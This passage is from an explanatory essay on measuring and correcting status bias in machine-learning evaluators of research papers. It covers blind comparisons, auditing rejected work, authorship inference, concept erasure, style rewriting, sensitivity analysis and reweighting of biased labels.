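The first part is the same for every paper, while the second grows with the probability that the author has high standing. Suppose the premium was 20 points with names and 5 without. The first evaluator then adds 13.5 points, relative to the second, to a paper whose text suggests a 90% chance of high standing, but only 1.5 points to a paper whose text suggests a 10% chance.

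The comparison can't detect the 5 points that remain in the blind decisions, because both evaluators would learn them.

Comparing two evaluators trained on different years under the *same* rule would show how much of the difference to expect from changes over time. Comparing the evaluators' scores is better than comparing their accuracy, because blind labels may be noisier.

### A second look at rejected work

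Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Fragility of Fairness* that a bank's fairness check on its borrowers covers only some of the people its model will judge, because of selective labels. An institution can fill this gap by fully reviewing a random sample of its rejections. It should mix them with other submissions so that the reviewers don't know which ones the evaluator rejected.

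Suppose a journal samples a tenth of the papers that the style-cue evaluator rejected. On average, the sample would contain 26 elite papers, of which 6 are good, and 46 other papers, of which 16 are good. Each sampled paper represents ten, so the evaluator must have rejected about 60 good elite papers and 160 other good papers. It accepted 240 good elite papers and 40 other good papers, so its acceptance rates for good papers were 80% and 20%. The difference of 60 percentage points is the evaluator's own status premium for good papers.

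If reviewers judged quality perfectly, those 72 extra reviews would estimate the 60-point gap to within about 12 points either way. More reviews would be needed if the bias were smaller or success were rare. At "la Caixa", only about 5% of proposals win funding, so a tenth of one year's rejections would probably contain no winners. The reviewers also have to be less biased than the record, or the sample will reproduce the record's bias.

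A school or employer can also admit or hire some applicants whom the evaluator rejected, then check its judgments against their later performance instead of a reviewer's opinion. The drawback is that some of these places go to people who do badly. Publishing randomly chosen rejected papers would reveal less, because appearing in a leading journal itself brings readers and citations.

### Identifying authors from the text

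A name-blind evaluator can respond to status only if the text contains some sign of it. One can check for such signs by training a separate model to predict from the anonymised text whether the author works at an elite institution. If the model does no better than guessing, the text probably doesn't reveal status to the evaluator.

Research on authorship identification suggests that a model can usually identify an author of an anonymized paper from its text and references. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a model on the text of arXiv papers and the names in their reference lists. Choosing among 2,070 candidates, it correctly identified one of a paper's authors 73.4% of the time. The first 512 words were enough for it to be correct more than 60% of the time. Accuracy was up to 25 percentage points higher for authors who cited themselves.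 The candidates had about 99 papers each in the data, so the result applies mainly to prolific researchers.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models only a paper's title, its abstract and five possible authors. The papers came out after the models' training data ended. The best model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another version of the test, it did about as well with junior authors as with senior ones. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11% on the same kind of task. The gap between people and models is uncertain, because the researchers made only about 100 judgements in total and it is odd that they did worse than guessing.

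The model's success depended on who the other four candidates were. Gloire and Mitra also had it keep a shortlist, the smallest set of names that together received at least half of its confidence. When the other candidates worked in unrelated fields, the shortlist averaged 1.8 names and included the true author 84% of the time. With the closest rivals they could find, it grew to 2.8 names and included the true author 51% of the time. Picking 2.8 of the five names at random would include the true author 56% of the time. The model was probably recognizing the topic more than an individual's way of thinking.

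A paper's topic may be enough for an evaluator to infer its authors' status. If only a few rich laboratories work on a question, the model doesn't need to identify which of them wrote the paper. Reviewers could also use such models to guess authors, which would weaken the blinding in future records.

### Removing status from inside the model

An evaluator may infer an author's standing from the text without using it in its scores. One can test whether the scores depend on standing by removing that information and checking whether they change.

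Deleting the words that reveal an applicant's group is often not enough to hide it from a model. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They turned each application into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model, and tried to predict the applicant's gender from it. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, their predictor gave the man the higher probability of being male 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After they removed names, pronouns and other obvious cues, it still did so 81.3% of the time.

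*Concept erasure* changes the embeddings, the numbers that represent a text, instead of the words. LEACE, one such method, adjusts the embeddings so that two groups have the same average. No linear classifier, meaning one that adds up weighted features, can then tell the groups apart, but a nonlinear classifier still might.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a related method on models that screen job applicants. They found the direction $u$ in which a model's internal numbers differ on average between two groups, then replaced each list of numbers $v$ with

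$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ points towards one group, and $b$ is the midpoint between the groups. The edit moves every applicant to that midpoint and leaves the rest of $v$ unchanged.

In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one to anonymised CVs. Several models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges, but their written reasoning in similar tests never mentioned race. The edit cut the bias to under 2.5 percentage points, even though the direction it used came from a separate data set that signalled race in other ways. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

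To test an evaluator of papers, one could show it the same texts with famous and obscure affiliations, find the direction in its activations that separates the two, and remove that direction. The evaluator would then rescore anonymous papers. If elite-sounding papers lost their advantage, the evaluator had been relying on something associated with prestige.

That something could be quality, because more of the elite papers in the 1,000-paper example were good. Making the two groups' averages equal would therefore change the scores even of an evaluator that used only quality. Isley and colleagues found this problem in admissions. When they made every feature uncorrelated with gender, the model moved towards admitting men and women in proportion to their numbers and chose a lower-scoring class than their preferred method did. Using the same texts to find the direction reduces the problem, because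 the texts don't differ in quality, but the model may still represent "from Harvard" partly as "probably good".

### Rewriting the style

A more direct test of the text channel is to rewrite a paper by an unknown author in the style of a leading department, and to do the reverse, while keeping every claim, method and result. An evaluator that had learned to judge quality should give the original and the rewrite the same score. Konan and colleagues edited accepted papers and showed that this kind of rewriting can change a trained evaluator's scores, but they didn't aim for the style of any particular group.

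Isley and colleagues ran the equivalent test for gender. They treated the programme's real admissions scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then added an average of $b$ points to men's scores, subtracted $b$ from women's, and trained models on the result. A language model rewrote each application in a male and a female version by changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. Their theory predicts that

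$$\text{effect of rewriting} = \text{effect with fair labels} + 2b\,(p_{\text{male}} - p_{\text{female}})$$

where $p_{\text{male}}$ and $p_{\text{female}}$ are the average probabilities that the applicant is a man, judging by each version. The difference between them was 0.91, so a 2-point gap in the labels should add about 1.8 points to the effect of rewriting. The measured effects broadly followed this line. When $b$ reached 2.5, the models ranked almost no women in the top fifth.

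The formula has the same form as the label equation. Even with fair labels, the effect of rewriting was −0.64 points, a small bias against men. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a proxy for them. A preference for an elite style could arise in the same way, as the 1,000-paper example showed.

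Style is also harder to isolate than gender, because changing the style can improve the paper, for example by making the introduction clearer. Researchers should therefore ask experts to compare the two versions blind. If the experts see no difference in merit and the evaluator still prefers the elite version, quality is an unlikely explanation. Researchers should also have an AI rewrite some papers without changing their style, since the evaluator may be reacting to AI prose itself. The test covers only style, because rewriting can't change a paper's topic or give it an expensive data set.

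### How wrong could the answer be?

All of these tests rely on judgements that may be wrong. Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong those judgements would have to be to overturn the result.

Suppose a blind panel rates 300 elite papers and 200 others as good. The evaluator accepted 210 of the elite papers (70%) and 120 of the others (60%), a gap of 10 points. Now suppose that up to a tenth of the papers rated good in each group are really weak. The gap is smallest if all the weak papers are among the accepted elite papers and the rejected others. Removing a tenth of each group in this way leaves the evaluator accepting 180 of 270 elite papers and 120 of 180 others, which is 66.7% in both groups. If the weak papers are instead all among the rejected elite papers and the accepted others, the gap is 22 points. The evaluator therefore shows a status premium at any error rate below 10%, whichever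 papers the panel wrongly rated good. This calculation ignores good papers that the panel rated as weak, which would widen the range of possible gaps.

Fawkes and colleagues automated this kind of calculation for three types of data problem at once, including biased proxy labels and missing outcomes for rejected people. All 14 standard fairness data sets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. Realistic amounts of error often made the range of possible answers too wide to be useful. Comparisons of acceptance rates were the least sensitive to error, while comparisons of success rates, as in an outcome test, were the most sensitive. Acceptance rates are robust partly because they don't depend on a measure of quality, but for the same reason they can't show whether a gap is deserved.

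### Better labels

Replacing the label addresses the problem at its source. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker of the patient-care tool to predict a mix of health and cost instead of cost alone. In the maker's national data, this change cut the excess illness of Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%. But changing the label lowers accuracy on the old one. In the team's own experiments, the patients ranked highest by a cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by an illness model. An institution that judged evaluators by how well they matched past decisions would reject such an improvement.

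Doctors who could overrule the tool corrected little of its bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores. This is a reason not to rely on human reviewers to correct a biased evaluator.

Hospitals already had data on illness, but journals and funders would have to pay for new ratings or replications. Blind-review records are a cheaper substitute, but they have the drawbacks described earlier.

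### Fewer inputs

Builders can also restrict what the model sees. Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant measures, such as past courses, grades and work experience. A language model scored every application on these measures, and a simple model learned each measure's weight from the biased labels. The measures revealed little about gender. The resulting model had almost no bias in the rewriting test, and of all the methods compared, it chose the class that was both best qualified and most balanced. It matched the biased labels less closely than a model with full embeddings but the original scores more closely, as the theory of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues predicts.

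Gong and colleagues found that general models given a written rubric barely beat guessing, which seems to point the other way. But they prompted those models with criteria and did not train them on rubric scores. They also measured success by agreement with journal tiers, which would penalise a model for ignoring any status premium in those tiers. Admissions staff may also find it easier than editors to say what they are looking for.

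A rubric helps less when the bias favours one of its criteria. When Isley and colleagues simulated labels that rewarded degrees in economics, business and engineering, their model learned to overvalue those degrees, and the quality of the class fell. A rubric for papers would probably include data quality, which is a real merit but easier to achieve at a rich department. The evaluator could overvalue data quality if the rubric kept it, but removing it would discard true information about the paper.

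### Reweighting the record

Another remedy keeps the labels but changes how much each one counts. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes that biased judges stay as close to the truth as their bias allows. In the simplest case, the true odds that an item deserves acceptance are then the recorded odds times a constant for each group. The method trains a model and checks whether it accepts both groups at the same rate. If not, it gives more weight to accepted items from the group with the lower rate and less weight to that group's rejected items, then trains again.

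Jiang and Nachum tested their reweighting method on a set of handwritten digits after changing the labels of a random 20% to "2". A model trained on these labels in the ordinary way recognised 88.2% of new digits, compared with 96.2% with reweighting and 97.9% when trained on the correct labels. But they gave the method the share of digits that should be twos, which was a tenth, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for paper selection, which is the share of each group's papers that deserves acceptance.

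If the assumed share is wrong, reweighting replaces one bias with another. In the 1,000-paper example, equal acceptance rates would overcorrect, because a larger share of the elite papers are good. Multiplying by a single constant wouldn't work either, because removing the premium requires multiplying the acceptance odds of papers from outside the elite by 2.25 if they are good and by 3.9 if they are weak.

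The loss in accuracy varies widely between datasets. When Jiang and Nachum required equal rates, the error rate rose from 9.4% to 9.6% on bank marketing data, but from 11.6% to 30.1% on data about crime in different communities. They counted errors against the recorded labels, so some of the increase may come from removing bias in those labels.

A rule that requires equal acceptance rates only among deserving papers allows the groups to differ in quality. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, in one model of biased labelling, this weaker rule can recover the best possible classifier, while requiring equal overall rates cannot. But a builder who has only the record must treat the accepted papers as the deserving ones, and in the 1,000-paper example about a quarter of them were weak. Blind ratings of a random sample of submissions, including rejected ones, would give a better estimate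 of how many papers in each group deserve acceptance.
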